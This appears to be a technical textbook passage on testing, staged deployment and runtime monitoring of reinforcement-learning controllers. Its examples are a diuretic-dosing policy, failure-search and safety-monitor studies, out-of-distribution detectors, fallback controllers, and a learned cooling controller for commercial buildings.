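Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, took evaluation into account from the start. Their pipeline, PROP-RL, learned when to give loop diuretics, which remove excess fluid, to hospital patients who needed oxygen. The policy makes one yes-or-no decision a day for up to eight days. The pipeline has five steps:

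1. Set aside the latest year of records (6,805 hospital stays in 2019) for the final test, and split the earlier 29,765 stays into training and validation sets in ten different ways.
2. Group patients' daily conditions into a small number of states, and try many such groupings.
3. Estimate how often clinicians give the drug in each state.
4. Train policies that avoid rare actions and uncertain states, choose the settings that do best across all ten splits, and retrain on all the earlier records.
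5. Evaluate the final policy once on the 2019 records.

The second step matters because the random start used to group patients can change the resulting policy. When Gottesman and colleagues repeatedly grouped sepsis patients into 100 states from different random starts, the policies agreed on treatment only 26% of the time.

PROP-RL also identifies states in which neither choice makes much difference, and leaves those decisions to clinicians. In the final policy, this applied to 36 of the 60 states. In another 22, the policy recommended what most clinicians already did. In the last two, it always recommended diuretics, which clinicians gave about a third of the time. Patients in these two states were older than average and had mild kidney impairment, which may explain the clinicians' caution, but the patients also showed signs of fluid overload.

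| | All 2019 stays | Stays that included either of the two states |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 6,805 | 2,152 |
| Effective sample size | 3,168 | 550 |
| Estimated mortality under clinicians | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Estimated mortality under the policy | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| 95% interval for the reduction, in percentage points | −0.03 to 1.05 | 0.38 to 2.75 |

The method also passes the test against a known answer, since actual mortality in 2019 was 6.2%. Both reductions amount to about 35 deaths, so nearly all of the estimated benefit comes from stays that included the two states where the policy disagrees with most clinicians. The pipeline has in effect reduced a large set of records to the question of whether these older patients should receive diuretics more often.

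Lee and colleagues removed parts of the pipeline to see what each contributed. Without the rule that leaves unimportant decisions to clinicians, every policy had an effective sample size below 10% of the validation set. When they kept that rule but used only one data split and one way of grouping patients, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than the clinicians'.

PROP-RL reduces the problems of small samples and settings that do well by chance, but it doesn't reduce unmeasured confounding. If clinicians withheld diuretics from some patients because of a danger that the records don't mention, any deaths among those patients may have been due to that danger rather than the lack of the drug. Lee and colleagues regard their result as a way to find policies worth testing on new patients.

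### Searching for failures

Engineers can learn little about rare disasters from averages, but if a simulator exists, they can search for these failures directly. Testing from random starting points is slow when the system fails once in 100,000 runs, so *search-based testing* uses the result of each run to choose the next.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) introduced STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for failures. It starts with a collection of episodes, each a sequence of situations and actions. A separate model, trained on past episodes, predicts which episodes are likely to end in failure. The algorithm keeps the most promising episodes, alters them, combines parts of them, and repeats the process. STARLA then runs the resulting episodes to check whether the system fails.

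Splicing and prediction would be hopeless if every situation were unique, so STARLA groups situations that have similar Q-values. To compare two states, it divides each action's Q-value by a constant d and rounds the result up to a whole number. The states belong together if these whole numbers match for every action, so a larger d makes the groups coarser. With d = 5, a saturated user with values of 37 and 40 is grouped with any user whose values are 36 and 39, but not with a rested user whose values are 50 and 40.

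*Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) distinguishes *reward faults*, which are episodes with too low a return, from *functional faults*, which are episodes that reach an unsafe state, whatever their return. A car that ignores a stop sign may arrive sooner and earn more reward, so checking returns alone would miss the fault. STARLA looks for functional faults, so it can find harm caused by a misaligned reward as well as harm caused by value error. However, someone must first define what counts as unsafe.

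With the same number of episodes, STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing in two agents trained by deep Q-learning, one that balanced a pole on a cart and one that drove a car up a hill. These are very simple tasks, so the results don't show how well the method would work in a power plant or a hospital ward. STARLA can also miss faults when the Q-values are wrong. If a network gives a dangerous state the same Q-values as a safe one, as KataGo did with its doomed ring of stones, STARLA puts both states in the same group and may not search there.

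Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, find test situations without using the agent's values. Their algorithm first searches for a way to complete the task. Whenever it reaches a dead end and has to back up, it marks the place as a *boundary state*, where a wrong move can lead to failure. Testers can then see how the agent behaves near these states. The researchers tried this on agents playing *Super Mario Bros.*

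A failure found by search proves that the system can fail in the simulator. Because the search targets failures, the number it finds does not estimate the failure rate. A search that finds none may only have been too short, and no search can find a failure that depends on something missing from the simulator. Engineers can also check specific predictions against known physics, as the operators of the cooling controller did before letting it run.

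### Silent running

In *silent running*, a system receives live data and records what it would do, while the existing decision maker stays in control. This is the first test on the kind of data the system will use in deployment, and the risk is small as long as nobody acts on its recommendations.

Old records can be cleaner than the data a live system receives. In the dexmedetomidine study, Lee and colleagues filled gaps in the Seoul records partly by interpolating between the measurements before and after. A live system can't do this, because the later measurement doesn't exist yet. Three of the model's 35 inputs were also unavailable in Salzburg. Running the system silently on live data would reveal both problems within days, along with delayed readings, wrong units and kinds of patient that the training data lacked. It also shows how often the system's recommendations differ from the decisions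 of the people it would advise, and experts can review those cases before anyone's treatment changes.

When a doctor rejects the system's recommendation, engineers can't observe what would have happened if the doctor had followed it. If the system suggests a low dose and the doctor gives a high one, the recorded outcome is that of the high dose. Engineers can compare predictions with outcomes only when the doctor and the system agree on both the current decision and the ones that follow, and those cases tend to be the easy ones. Running the system silently for more months adds records for off-policy evaluation, but the new records have the same confounding as the old ones. Lee and colleagues plan to compare the model's recommendations with clinicians' decisions on new patients, then run a small feasibility trial if the results are good.

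### Live trials in stages

Only a trial in which the system's choices take effect can show what those choices do. A cautious team begins with a small group, has a person approve each action, and decides in advance what the system may do and when the trial must stop. If the results are good, the team extends the trial to more cases and requires fewer approvals. Random assignment to the system or to usual practice removes confounding on average, including from unrecorded factors. A trial that also measures the outcome people want, and not just the reward, can expose a reward gap that off-policy evaluation would miss.

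The early stages are too small to detect rare harms. If 300 patients go through a trial without a particular kind of failure, the true rate of that failure could still be as high as 1%. Small benefits are also hard to confirm. A trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%, the overall effect estimated for PROP-RL. It would need about 1,800 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the estimated fall from 3.8% to 2.2% among patients who pass through the two disputed states. The Michigan hospital had 2,152 such stays in 2019, so it could enrol enough patients in under two years if the estimated effect is real.

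Human approval makes the early stages safer, but the results then show how well the doctor and the system perform together. If doctors reject the worst recommendations, good outcomes don't show that the system could safely act without approval, so the team needs new evidence before it removes the approval requirement.

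## Monitoring the system while it runs

A system that did well in its trials can fail months later, because sensors wear out, users change their habits and rare situations eventually come up. Once people stop approving each action, the operator needs a *monitor*, a separate program that watches the system and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The alarm may alert a person or hand control to another program.

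### What a monitor can watch

The gap between a prediction and the real outcome can come from estimation error, a changed environment or a flawed reward. No single signal reliably covers all three:

| What the monitor watches | Estimation error | Environment change | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Only on unfamiliar inputs | If inputs look different | No |
| Transitions from one state to the next | No | If actions have different effects | No |
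| Disagreement between value networks | Unless the networks share the error | If inputs become unfamiliar | No |
| Predicted against received return | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predicted safety violations | If it leads to a known kind of violation | If it leads to a known kind of violation | If violations include harm that the reward omits |

Suppose that in summer a notification to a rested user earns 12 minutes instead of 18, while users tire and recover exactly as before. Monitors of inputs and transitions detect nothing, because only the rewards have changed. The value networks still agree on a predicted return of 50, but the alternating policy now earns 33.3. A monitor that compares predicted with received return would detect the difference of 16.7, but it would not identify the cause, and it would miss errors that cancel out.

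If the app sends teasers that users regret opening, users still spend the predicted number of minutes in the app, and the first four signals look normal. A monitor for safety violations can catch this harm only if someone has defined a violation by something other than minutes.

### Learning to predict a violation

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, built a monitor that predicts safety violations from an agent's Q-values. It works in six steps:

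1. Run the trained agent from many starting points and label each episode safe or unsafe. For a pole-balancing task, this gave 2,200 episodes, of which 215 were unsafe.
2. Group situations that have similar Q-values, using the same rounding rule as STARLA. This reduced 424,962 situations in the pole task to 1,659 groups.
3. Describe each episode by a list of ones and zeros showing which groups the agent visited, ignoring the order.
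4. Train a random forest on these lists. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the episodes, which vote on whether an episode will end in a violation.
5. While the agent runs, update the list after every step and let the trees vote again.
6. Raise an alarm when the vote crosses a threshold.

The researchers compared three thresholds. If a share p of the m trees votes "unsafe", the monitor calculates an interval around it:

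$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

The cautious rule raises an alarm when the top of the interval reaches 50%, the middle rule when p does, and the strictest when the bottom does. With 100 trees, these rules need 41, 50 and 60 votes. The interval describes disagreement among the trees and isn't a 95% range for the true risk. Using 400 trees would halve its width and raise the cautious rule's threshold from 41% to 45% of the votes, without giving the monitor any more data.

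Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 new episodes of each of three simulated tasks. With the cautious rule, the results were these:

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average share of the episode left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 11 (1%) | 71% |
| Driving a car up a hill | 132 of 132 | 2 (0.2%) | 77% |
| Driving on a motorway | 40 of 59 | 46 (4.8%) | 45% |

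The pole task shows why it helps to define violations separately from reward. The agent earned a point for each step that the pole stayed up, and it averaged 193 out of 200. But in about a tenth of the episodes, the cart ran too far along its track, which counted as a violation.

On the motorway, where a violation meant a collision, the monitor missed 19 collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. The 45% there amounts to only about three steps of warning, compared with about 104 in the pole task. The strictest rule removed all 11 false alarms in the pole task but delayed the average alarm from step 41 to step 57. On the motorway, it only reduced false alarms from 46 to 38.

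SMARLA doesn't need accurate Q-values, as long as the errors that precede a violation form a recognisable pattern. However, the test episodes came from the same simulators as the training episodes, so the results don't show how well the monitor works in a changed environment. When the agent reaches a group that never came up in training, an operator can stop the system or ignore the group and rely on the rest of the list. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose to ignore such groups, which were rare in their tests. After a real change they might be common, and a monitor that ignores them would miss the clearest sign that the environment had changed.

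### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Situations unlike the training data are called *out-of-distribution*. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the conditions a system is meant to handle from those its model has learned. A Chinese road sign is outside the intended conditions of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within them, but the training data may contain too few examples for the car's model to recognise it. The model can also fail to learn a sign that appears in the data. A detector that compares inputs with the training data may catch the Chinese sign and the rare one, but it is likely to miss the sign the model failed to learn, because that sign resembles the training data.

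In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. They trained each detector on 30 normal flights, then introduced one of nine faults a third of the way through new flights. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a faulty step higher than a normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

They had to choose the normal steps carefully, because some detectors' scores rise towards the end of every flight. One detector scored 0.81 on flights without any fault when the researchers simply labelled the later steps as faulty. They therefore compared each faulty step with the same moment of a fault-free flight, and that detector's average result on real faults fell from 0.90 to 0.54. The table shows five of the eight detectors, averaged over all nine faults:

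| Detector | What it watches | AUROC | Normal steps flagged when it catches 95% of faulty ones | Average delay (334 = no alarm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Transitions | 0.874 | 38% | 272 steps |
| Time-series features | Recent inputs | 0.839 | 38% | 49 steps |
| Density estimate | Current input | 0.730 | 61% | 163 steps |
| Ensemble disagreement | Predicted transitions | 0.720 | 64% | 132 steps |
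| Cumulative sum | Deviations added up over time | 0.495 | 81% | 146 steps |

PEDM uses an ensemble of networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and scores each step by the smallest error among the predictions. It separated faulty from normal steps best but was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its alarm threshold was the highest score from any normal step in the validation data, and scores after a fault often didn't exceed it until late in the flight, if at all. The time-series detector separated the steps slightly less well but raised alarms much sooner.

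The type of fault mattered even more than the detector. The best AUROC was 0.999 for noisy sensors and 0.919 for a stuck engine control. It was only 0.697 when the lander received readings from a few steps earlier, because each old reading is plausible on its own. The hardest fault to detect changed the lander's movement only when it fired its main engine, and the best AUROC was 0.636.

ACTI, a newer method from the same team, did better in a larger comparison. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. ACTI trains one network to predict the next state and another to infer the previous one. It then measures how far the difference between the two networks' fits is from its normal value at that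 point in an episode, and averages this over 20 steps.

ACTI had an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. When each method caught 95% of faulty steps, ACTI also flagged 13% of normal ones, while PEDM flagged 22%. ACTI was also over 100 times faster to compute. It did not need its backward-looking network. A version with only the forward network was about as accurate and raised alarms slightly sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend using that instead. The gains came from using the action, correcting for the normal course of an episode and averaging over time.

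These scores come mostly from easier faults than those in the first comparison. The researchers could use only four of the nine faults in every environment, and those four did not include delayed readings or the main-engine fault. In the two environments where they could test delayed readings, ACTI's AUROC was about 0.68.

The average delay of 11 steps also needs some context. The researchers set nearly every detector's threshold so that it flagged about 5% of normal steps. An alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps would take only 19 steps, on average, to go off after a fault. (Real false alarms tend to come in clusters, which is probably why some detectors with the same 5% rate took over 100 steps.)

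Detectors can also be much simpler. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only two features of each sensor's recent readings: their average and how similar the latest reading is to the earlier ones. DEXTER, an older method, used 794. On standard tests, DEEDEE needed about 600 times less computation than strong alternatives and was about five percentage points more accurate. The ACTI comparison included DEXTER but not DEEDEE, so it doesn't show which of the two newer methods is better.

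A change that affects only rewards does not show up in inputs or transitions. When Mittag and colleagues changed only the rewards, the scores of their 15 detectors stayed exactly the same. A simple detector that used the rewards had an AUROC of 0.51 for the smallest change and 0.96 for the largest.

### Watching the value networks disagree

Disagreement between critics can help before a system is released as well as afterwards. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) used it to decide whether a robot policy was ready to leave the simulator. They trained several critics to be accurate under ordinary simulated physics and to deviate from their training targets on data with altered physics, such as a heavier robot. High disagreement signals physics that the policy hasn't learned to handle.

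For the test, an existing safe policy controlled a real four-legged robot on ten walks. The critics evaluated the recordings, so the new policy didn't have to control the robot. After training that varied the mass of the robot's body by up to 1 kilogram in either direction, the critics disagreed too much and the method rejected the policy. The researchers widened the range to 3 kilograms and trained the policy further, then widened the range of ground friction and trained it again until it passed. The robot then completed every 60-second trial on concrete, carpet and resin-coated terrazzo, including with a 3-kilogram load.

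These trials show that the method approved a policy that worked, but not that the rejected policy would have failed. Danesh and colleagues found some evidence for that in simulation, where they ran policies on a robot whether or not the method approved them, and returns were higher when the critics disagreed less. The method also needs recordings that represent the robot's future conditions. If the safe policy had walked only on flat ground, the critics could not be used to judge how a new policy would handle stairs.

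Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, trained an ensemble to control generators, batteries and other equipment in a simulated local electricity grid, and used disagreement among its critics while the controller was running. Each critic predicts a distribution of returns, and the distance of each distribution from the ensemble's average distribution measures epistemic uncertainty.

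Zhang then simulated two attackers who falsified readings such as voltages and line loads, changing each by no more than a fixed amount. One had full access to the controller's networks and could calculate the most damaging changes directly. The other could only try different readings and see how the controller responded. Epistemic uncertainty generally rose as the attacker with full access refined the false readings, but with the other attacker it rose only at some times of day. Both attackers tried to worsen the predicted return or cost, and neither tried to keep the critics in agreement. An attacker who knew about the monitor might do both, so these results don't show that the monitor would withstand a deliberate attempt to evade it.

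The ensemble was barely better than standard methods at recognising unfamiliar conditions in general. With five networks, its AUROC was 0.979, compared with 0.977 for a simple density estimate. But its uncertainty predicted harm better. Across unfamiliar episodes, its uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.61 with lost reward, while the correlations for four standard novelty scores were between −0.22 and −0.16. Many unusual days are harmless, and a monitor that reacts only to novelty can't distinguish them from dangerous ones.

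### A value function that predicts falls

A learned value function can serve as a monitor. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained one to estimate whether a humanoid robot can still be saved from falling. The robot has a policy for ordinary tasks and a separate balancing policy as a fallback. The value function predicts how close the balancing policy would get the robot to standing upright and still within three seconds. A high value is bad here because it means the robot would stay far from that position.

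If g is the distance from a stable standing position, the value is the expected minimum of g over those three seconds. A bootstrapped target combines the lowest distance observed over a few steps with the value of the state that follows:

$$\text{target}=\min\big(g_{\text{lowest so far}},\,V(\text{next state})\big)$$

This target is too high on average, even when V is exactly right. Suppose the lowest distance so far is 0.5, and from the next state the robot is equally likely to recover fully (a distance of 0) or to get no closer than 1. The lowest distance overall will be 0 or 0.5, so the true value is 0.25. But the value of the next state is 0.5, the average of 0 and 1, so the target is min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. This overestimation causes needless alarms, rather than making an agent too willing to act as it does in Q-learning.

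Feng and colleagues corrected the bias by also training the network on observed outcomes. They ran the balancing policy 32 times from each of a smaller set of states and averaged the results. In a simpler simulated system, adding such outcomes reduced the mean squared error from 0.015 to 0.006. When trained without them, the humanoid monitor raised too many alarms during normal walking.

Missing data can cause the opposite error. In the simpler system, the network trained only on bootstrapped targets was too optimistic overall because it extrapolated good values to states it had never seen. The researchers trained another policy to seek unfamiliar states that might still be recoverable, and added the results to the training data. After 30 rounds, the monitor recognised 89% of recoverable states in a difficult test with hard pushes, up from 67%. If a state remains too uncertain, the monitor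 treats it as unrecoverable.

The researchers then tested the monitor on a simulated robot that was walking normally and on one with very noisy, intermittent sensors. Each row of the table covers 4,096 trials:

| Walker | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials with a switch to balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal | 0.30 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
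| Noisy sensors | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Noisy sensors | 0.30 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

With the normal walker, the monitor predicted every fall, but under the hardest pushes, switching to the fallback prevented only about a quarter of them. Sometimes the fallback can't keep the robot upright even with a warning. With noisy sensors, the monitor prevented most falls but switched to the fallback in nearly every trial, including many in which the robot would have stayed up. That may be acceptable for protecting a prototype, but it would leave the robot little time to do its work.

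Under the hardest pushes, the robot hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after the monitor predicted a fall with high confidence. This leaves enough time for an automatic response but not for a person to decide what to do. Feng and colleagues also ran the monitor on a real robot but gave no failure rates for those tests.

### How many alarms are real

Dangerous decisions are rare in most deployed systems, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of safe decisions would raise about three false alarms a day.

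Suppose one decision in 10,000 is dangerous and the monitor catches 99% of those. In a million decisions, 100 are dangerous and the monitor catches 99. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 safe ones. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

$$\frac{99}{99+9{,}999}\approx1\%$$

A dangerous decision comes up about every 35 days, and in that time the operator sees about 100 false alarms. Catching every dangerous decision instead of 99% of them would hardly change the result. The false alarm rate matters much more:

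| False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 a day | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3 a day | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1 every 3.5 days | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 every 35 days | 50% |

Most of the detectors in the ACTI study were set to the 5% false-alarm rate in the first row. If the best-ranked lander detector had to catch 95% of faulty steps, its false-alarm rate would be 38%, which would mean 109 false alarms a day.

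Confirming that a false alarm rate is low also takes a long time. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.01%, an operator would need about 30,000 safe decisions without an alarm, which would take 104 days at this pace.

Waiting for two alarms in a row can reduce false alarms. If false alarms were independent, this would cut a false alarm rate of 1% to 0.01%, and about half of all alarms would be real. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because consecutive inputs are similar and whatever caused one false alarm will often cause another. Waiting for the second alarm also delays the response by five minutes.

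Whether it is acceptable for only 1% of alarms to be real depends on what each alarm costs. Suppose a real alarm prevents $10,000 of damage, and each alarm costs $20 because it switches a building to a less efficient controller. There are about 102 alarms for every real one, so they cost $2,040 and the monitor is worth having. If an engineer had to investigate each alarm for $100, the total would be $10,200, more than the damage prevented. The engineer would also probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before a real one came.

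### Stopping, falling back or asking a person

Stopping is the simplest response, and it works when inaction is harmless. The notification app can send nothing. But a walking robot that loses power falls over, a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash, and a patient may still need a drug infusion. Holding the last setting isn't necessarily safe either, because a dose that suited a patient an hour ago may now be too high.

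When stopping is dangerous, the system needs a *fallback controller*, a simpler, trusted one that takes over from the learned controller. In an early study of video streaming, a policy trained with deep reinforcement learning outperformed other methods when network conditions matched its training, but simple rules did better when conditions differed. The researchers tried three ways of measuring the policy's uncertainty and switched to a simple rule when the uncertainty was high. Their preliminary results suggested that this switch was essential for getting the benefits of learning without its failures.

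In Zhang's power-network study, the fallback is a conventional optimiser that finds the cheapest settings for the current hour within the grid's limits. To choose the threshold, Zhang collected situations in which the learned controller did much worse than a reference controller, and set the threshold low enough to catch a chosen share of them:

| Share of known bad situations caught | Test episodes with a switch to the optimiser | Reduction in excess cost from breaking grid limits |
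|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 80% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

If the optimiser had taken over in a random 75.8% of episodes, it would have removed about 75.8% of the excess cost on average, so much of the 94% comes from using the optimiser so often. Choosing episodes by disagreement still helps, especially in the second row, where it removes 88.0% of the excess cost instead of the roughly 61.5% expected from random choice. But if a company's fallback must run three-quarters of the time under realistic conditions, the company should ask whether it needs the learned controller at all.

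A fallback must also be able to handle the state in which it takes over. If the monitor waits until the learned controller is clearly failing, the robot may already be falling. Feng and colleagues avoid this by monitoring whether the fallback can still recover, rather than how confident the task policy is. Their fallback, a balancing policy, also keeps control until the robot is standing still, which prevents rapid switching between the two policies.

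The fallback also should not depend on the same faulty part as the learned controller. Zhang's optimiser calculates its settings from grid measurements, so falsified readings could mislead it too. A fallback that uses separate sensors, or none, would be safer against such an attack.

Asking a person makes sense when there is time and the person knows something the system doesn't. Someone can check within five minutes whether a sensor has come loose, but can't react within 0.58 seconds. The system still needs a safe default in case nobody answers. The fallback can also take over immediately while a person works out what went wrong and decides when to switch back. Hodge and colleagues recommend planning the response before release, including the immediate action, how to assess the effect of an alert and how to fix its cause. The cooling controller in the next section had such rules for switching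 it off.

### Waiting for the outcome

The most direct check is to compare predicted returns with the rewards received, but this is often too slow to prevent harm. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a decision every five minutes, 95% of the weight in a return falls within the first 25 hours. The controller therefore makes about 300 more decisions before the operator can check one prediction.

An operator can check a prediction sooner by comparing it with the next reward plus the next prediction. The difference is the Bellman error, which can be small even when the value error is large. Ordinary variation in rewards can also hide a real change. If a single message's reward has a standard deviation of 18 minutes, the operator needs about 36 messages before a 6-minute drop in the average reward is twice its standard error. An app with a million users collects that much data almost immediately,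 but a system that serves a single building or patient doesn't.

Detecting a problem from real outcomes can take much longer. Suppose a hospital treats ten sepsis patients a week with the help of a learned system, and their 90-day mortality rises from 20% to 25%. The hospital would need outcomes from about 530 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Treating that many would take a year, and the last outcomes would arrive three months later. About 26 more of these patients would die than at the earlier rate.

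A monitor that reacts sooner has to rely on predictors of the outcome, such as unfamiliar inputs, disagreement or a learned risk of violation. Once it intervenes, it is also hard to tell whether the alarm was right, because nobody sees what would have happened to the plant under the learned controller. Zolfagharian and colleagues could count false alarms because they let every simulated episode run to the end. On a real plant, engineers can replay the situation in a simulator, if they have a good one. Where a mistake would do little harm, they can also leave the learned controller in charge after a random sample of alarms and see what happens.

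## A cooling controller in two commercial buildings

A cooling plant shows the effect of a decision much sooner than a hospital does. If an operator changes the flow through a pump, the plant settles at the new flow within about five minutes. DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building-management systems, tested a learned value function on real cooling plants. Their controller, BCOOLER, ran the cooling on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes the faults the team found as well as the savings.

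### The plant and its twelve settings

In a large building, cold water absorbs heat from the indoor air and returns to the cooling plant warmer. Machines called chillers cool the water again by moving the heat into a second loop, the condenser water, which carries the heat to cooling towers outside. In cold weather, some plants can cool the water without running the chillers' compressors, which is known as free cooling.

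A rule-based program normally decides which machines run and gives each one a target, such as a water temperature. BCOOLER took over these choices and left the machines' own controls in place. Every five minutes it proposed a value for each of 12 settings. At one site they were these:

| Part of the plant | Settings |
|---|---|
| Chillers | Number running (0 to 3); water temperature for each of three chillers (40 to 52°F) |
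| Free cooling | Number of chillers in this mode (0 to 3); water temperature (42 to 52°F) |
| Cooling towers | Number running (1 to 3); temperature (40 to 100°F) |
| Condenser water pumps | Number running (1 to 3); flow (700 to 5,400 gallons a minute) |
| Chilled water pumps | Number running (1 to 3); pressure difference (12.5 to 20 psi) |

### What the networks predicted

Each of BCOOLER's networks took the 12 proposed settings and 50 sensor readings as input and produced 25 outputs. One output was the plant's predicted average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 were the predicted highest or lowest values of certain measurements, such as a water temperature, over the same period. The reward was the negative of energy use, so the action with the lowest predicted power had the highest Q-value.

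The training targets came from observed results instead of bootstrapping. If the plant drew 410, 400 and 390 kilowatts in the three five-minute steps after a decision, the power target was 400. If the water temperature peaked at 44.6°F, that was the temperature target.

The engineers chose a fixed horizon partly because building managers found it easier to understand than a discount factor. They avoided bootstrapping because it is awkward for a maximum over time and unreliable when a log comes from another policy. It would also have required searching a huge number of possible actions for every training target.

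However, the networks did not account for anything after the first 15 minutes. Chillers were not supposed to switch on or off more than once every two hours, so choosing how many to run required a two-hour forecast. The engineers therefore wrote rules for the number of chillers and left the other settings to the learned model.

### Scoring 100,000 candidates

Trying just four values for each continuous setting would produce about 10 million combinations. BCOOLER kept only combinations that satisfied 59 rules about the settings themselves, and scored at most 100,000 of them. Most of those were close to the current settings, but a few were larger changes. The whole decision had to take less than a minute.

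An ensemble of ten networks, which received the training data in different orders, evaluated each candidate. For a measurement that must stay below a limit u, BCOOLER kept candidate a only if

$$\mu_c(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_c(a)\le u$$

where μ_c is the average of the ten predictions, σ_c is their standard deviation, and α is a weight that the team set to 1. Among the remaining candidates, it chose the one with the highest score:

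$$\text{score}(a)=-\mu_E(a)-\alpha\,\sigma_E(a)$$

Here μ_E and σ_E are the average and standard deviation of the ten power predictions.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F, and there are three candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted peak temperature (°F) | Peak plus uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 380 ± 10 | 44.7 ± 0.6 | 45.3 | Discarded |
| B | 390 ± 25 | 44.2 ± 0.5 | 44.7 | −415 |
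| C | 400 ± 5 | 44.0 ± 0.2 | 44.2 | −405 |

By the averages alone, A is within the limit and uses the least power. With the uncertainty added, A exceeds the limit, and B scores lower than C because the networks disagree about B's power use, so BCOOLER would choose C. If α were 0.5, A would be exactly at the limit and have the highest score, −385, so the choice can depend heavily on this weight.

BCOOLER explored in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 a day. In these decisions, it still discarded A but added the uncertainty to the score instead of subtracting it. B then scored −365 and C −395, which made B the more likely choice. Exploring gave the networks data on settings where their predictions were uncertain.

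BCOOLER avoided bootstrapping but was still subject to the optimiser's curse, because it picked the best of up to 100,000 estimates. If their errors were independent and normally distributed, the chosen estimate could be too favourable by about 4.4 standard deviations. Similar settings share much of their error, so the real figure was probably far smaller, but nobody measured it. The safety margin was modest. Even if the networks' disagreement matched the true spread of normally distributed errors, a setting that only just passed would break the limit about 16% of the time. The disagreement also doesn't cover chance events, such as a crowd arriving at the shops.

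### The model that ignored the settings

Early versions of the model predicted the recorded results well. But when the engineers changed only a setting in the input, the prediction often stayed the same. The model's only purpose was to compare candidate settings, and it could not do this because it relied entirely on the sensor readings.

The cause was the historical data, less than a year of records from the rule-based controller. That controller always made the same choice in the same situation, and many of its settings never changed at all. A simplified plant shows why this is a problem. Suppose its power use in kilowatts is 0.5 times the cooling load in tons, plus 60 for each pump. The old controller runs one pump at 300 tons, two at 600 and three at 900, so the log contains power readings of 210, 420 and 630. Three networks might make these predictions for a load of 600 tons:

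| | 1 pump | 2 pumps (recorded) | 3 pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True power | 360 | 420 | 480 |
| Network that uses only load (0.7 × load) | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| Network that uses only pumps (210 × pumps) | 210 | 420 | 630 |
| Network that is always 20 too high | 380 | 440 | 500 |

The first two networks match every record in the log exactly. Removing a pump actually saves 60 kilowatts, but one network predicts no saving and the other predicts 210 kilowatts. Neither more data from the same controller nor testing on records held back from training would help. Only the third network predicts the saving correctly, although it is wrong on every record in the log.

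The ensemble offered no protection either. If all ten networks ignore a setting, changing it alters neither their average nor their disagreement.

To find such faults, the engineers wrote *unit tests*, a software term for small checks with known answers. They began with relationships that cooling experts expected, then estimated their size from records with similar weather and load. At an outdoor wet-bulb temperature (which reflects humidity as well as heat) of 55 to 60°F, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. Each test changed one setting in a real situation and compared the predicted change with the expected one. In the simplified plant, going from two pumps to three should add 60 kilowatts, and the three networks predict increases of 0, 210 and 60 kilowatts.

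The team ended up with a few dozen relationships and combined the tests into one number:

$$\text{test error}=\text{average of }\frac{|\text{predicted change}-\text{expected change}|}{\text{typical size of the change}}$$

This became the main criterion for deploying a new model. It is a much better guide than prediction error, but it covers only relationships that somebody thought to test. It also changes one setting at a time, so it can miss mistakes about how settings interact. The expected changes came partly from the same historical records, and matching those records on load and weather may not remove every other difference between them.

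### Accepting a higher prediction error

The engineers fixed much of the problem by giving the networks less information. They kept 50 of the 176 available sensor readings, which left fewer that could act as a proxy for a setting. They also split the network into parts and gave each part only the inputs relevant to its predictions. Predicting water flow might require the flow setting and a few nearby sensors, while predicting energy required almost every setting.

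These changes sometimes raised the ordinary prediction error, which the team accepted in exchange for a model that responded to the settings. As in the notification app, an error that is the same for every action doesn't change how the actions rank, but it can affect which ones pass the limits. If every temperature prediction is 1°F too low, BCOOLER may still rank the candidates correctly but let through some that break the limit.

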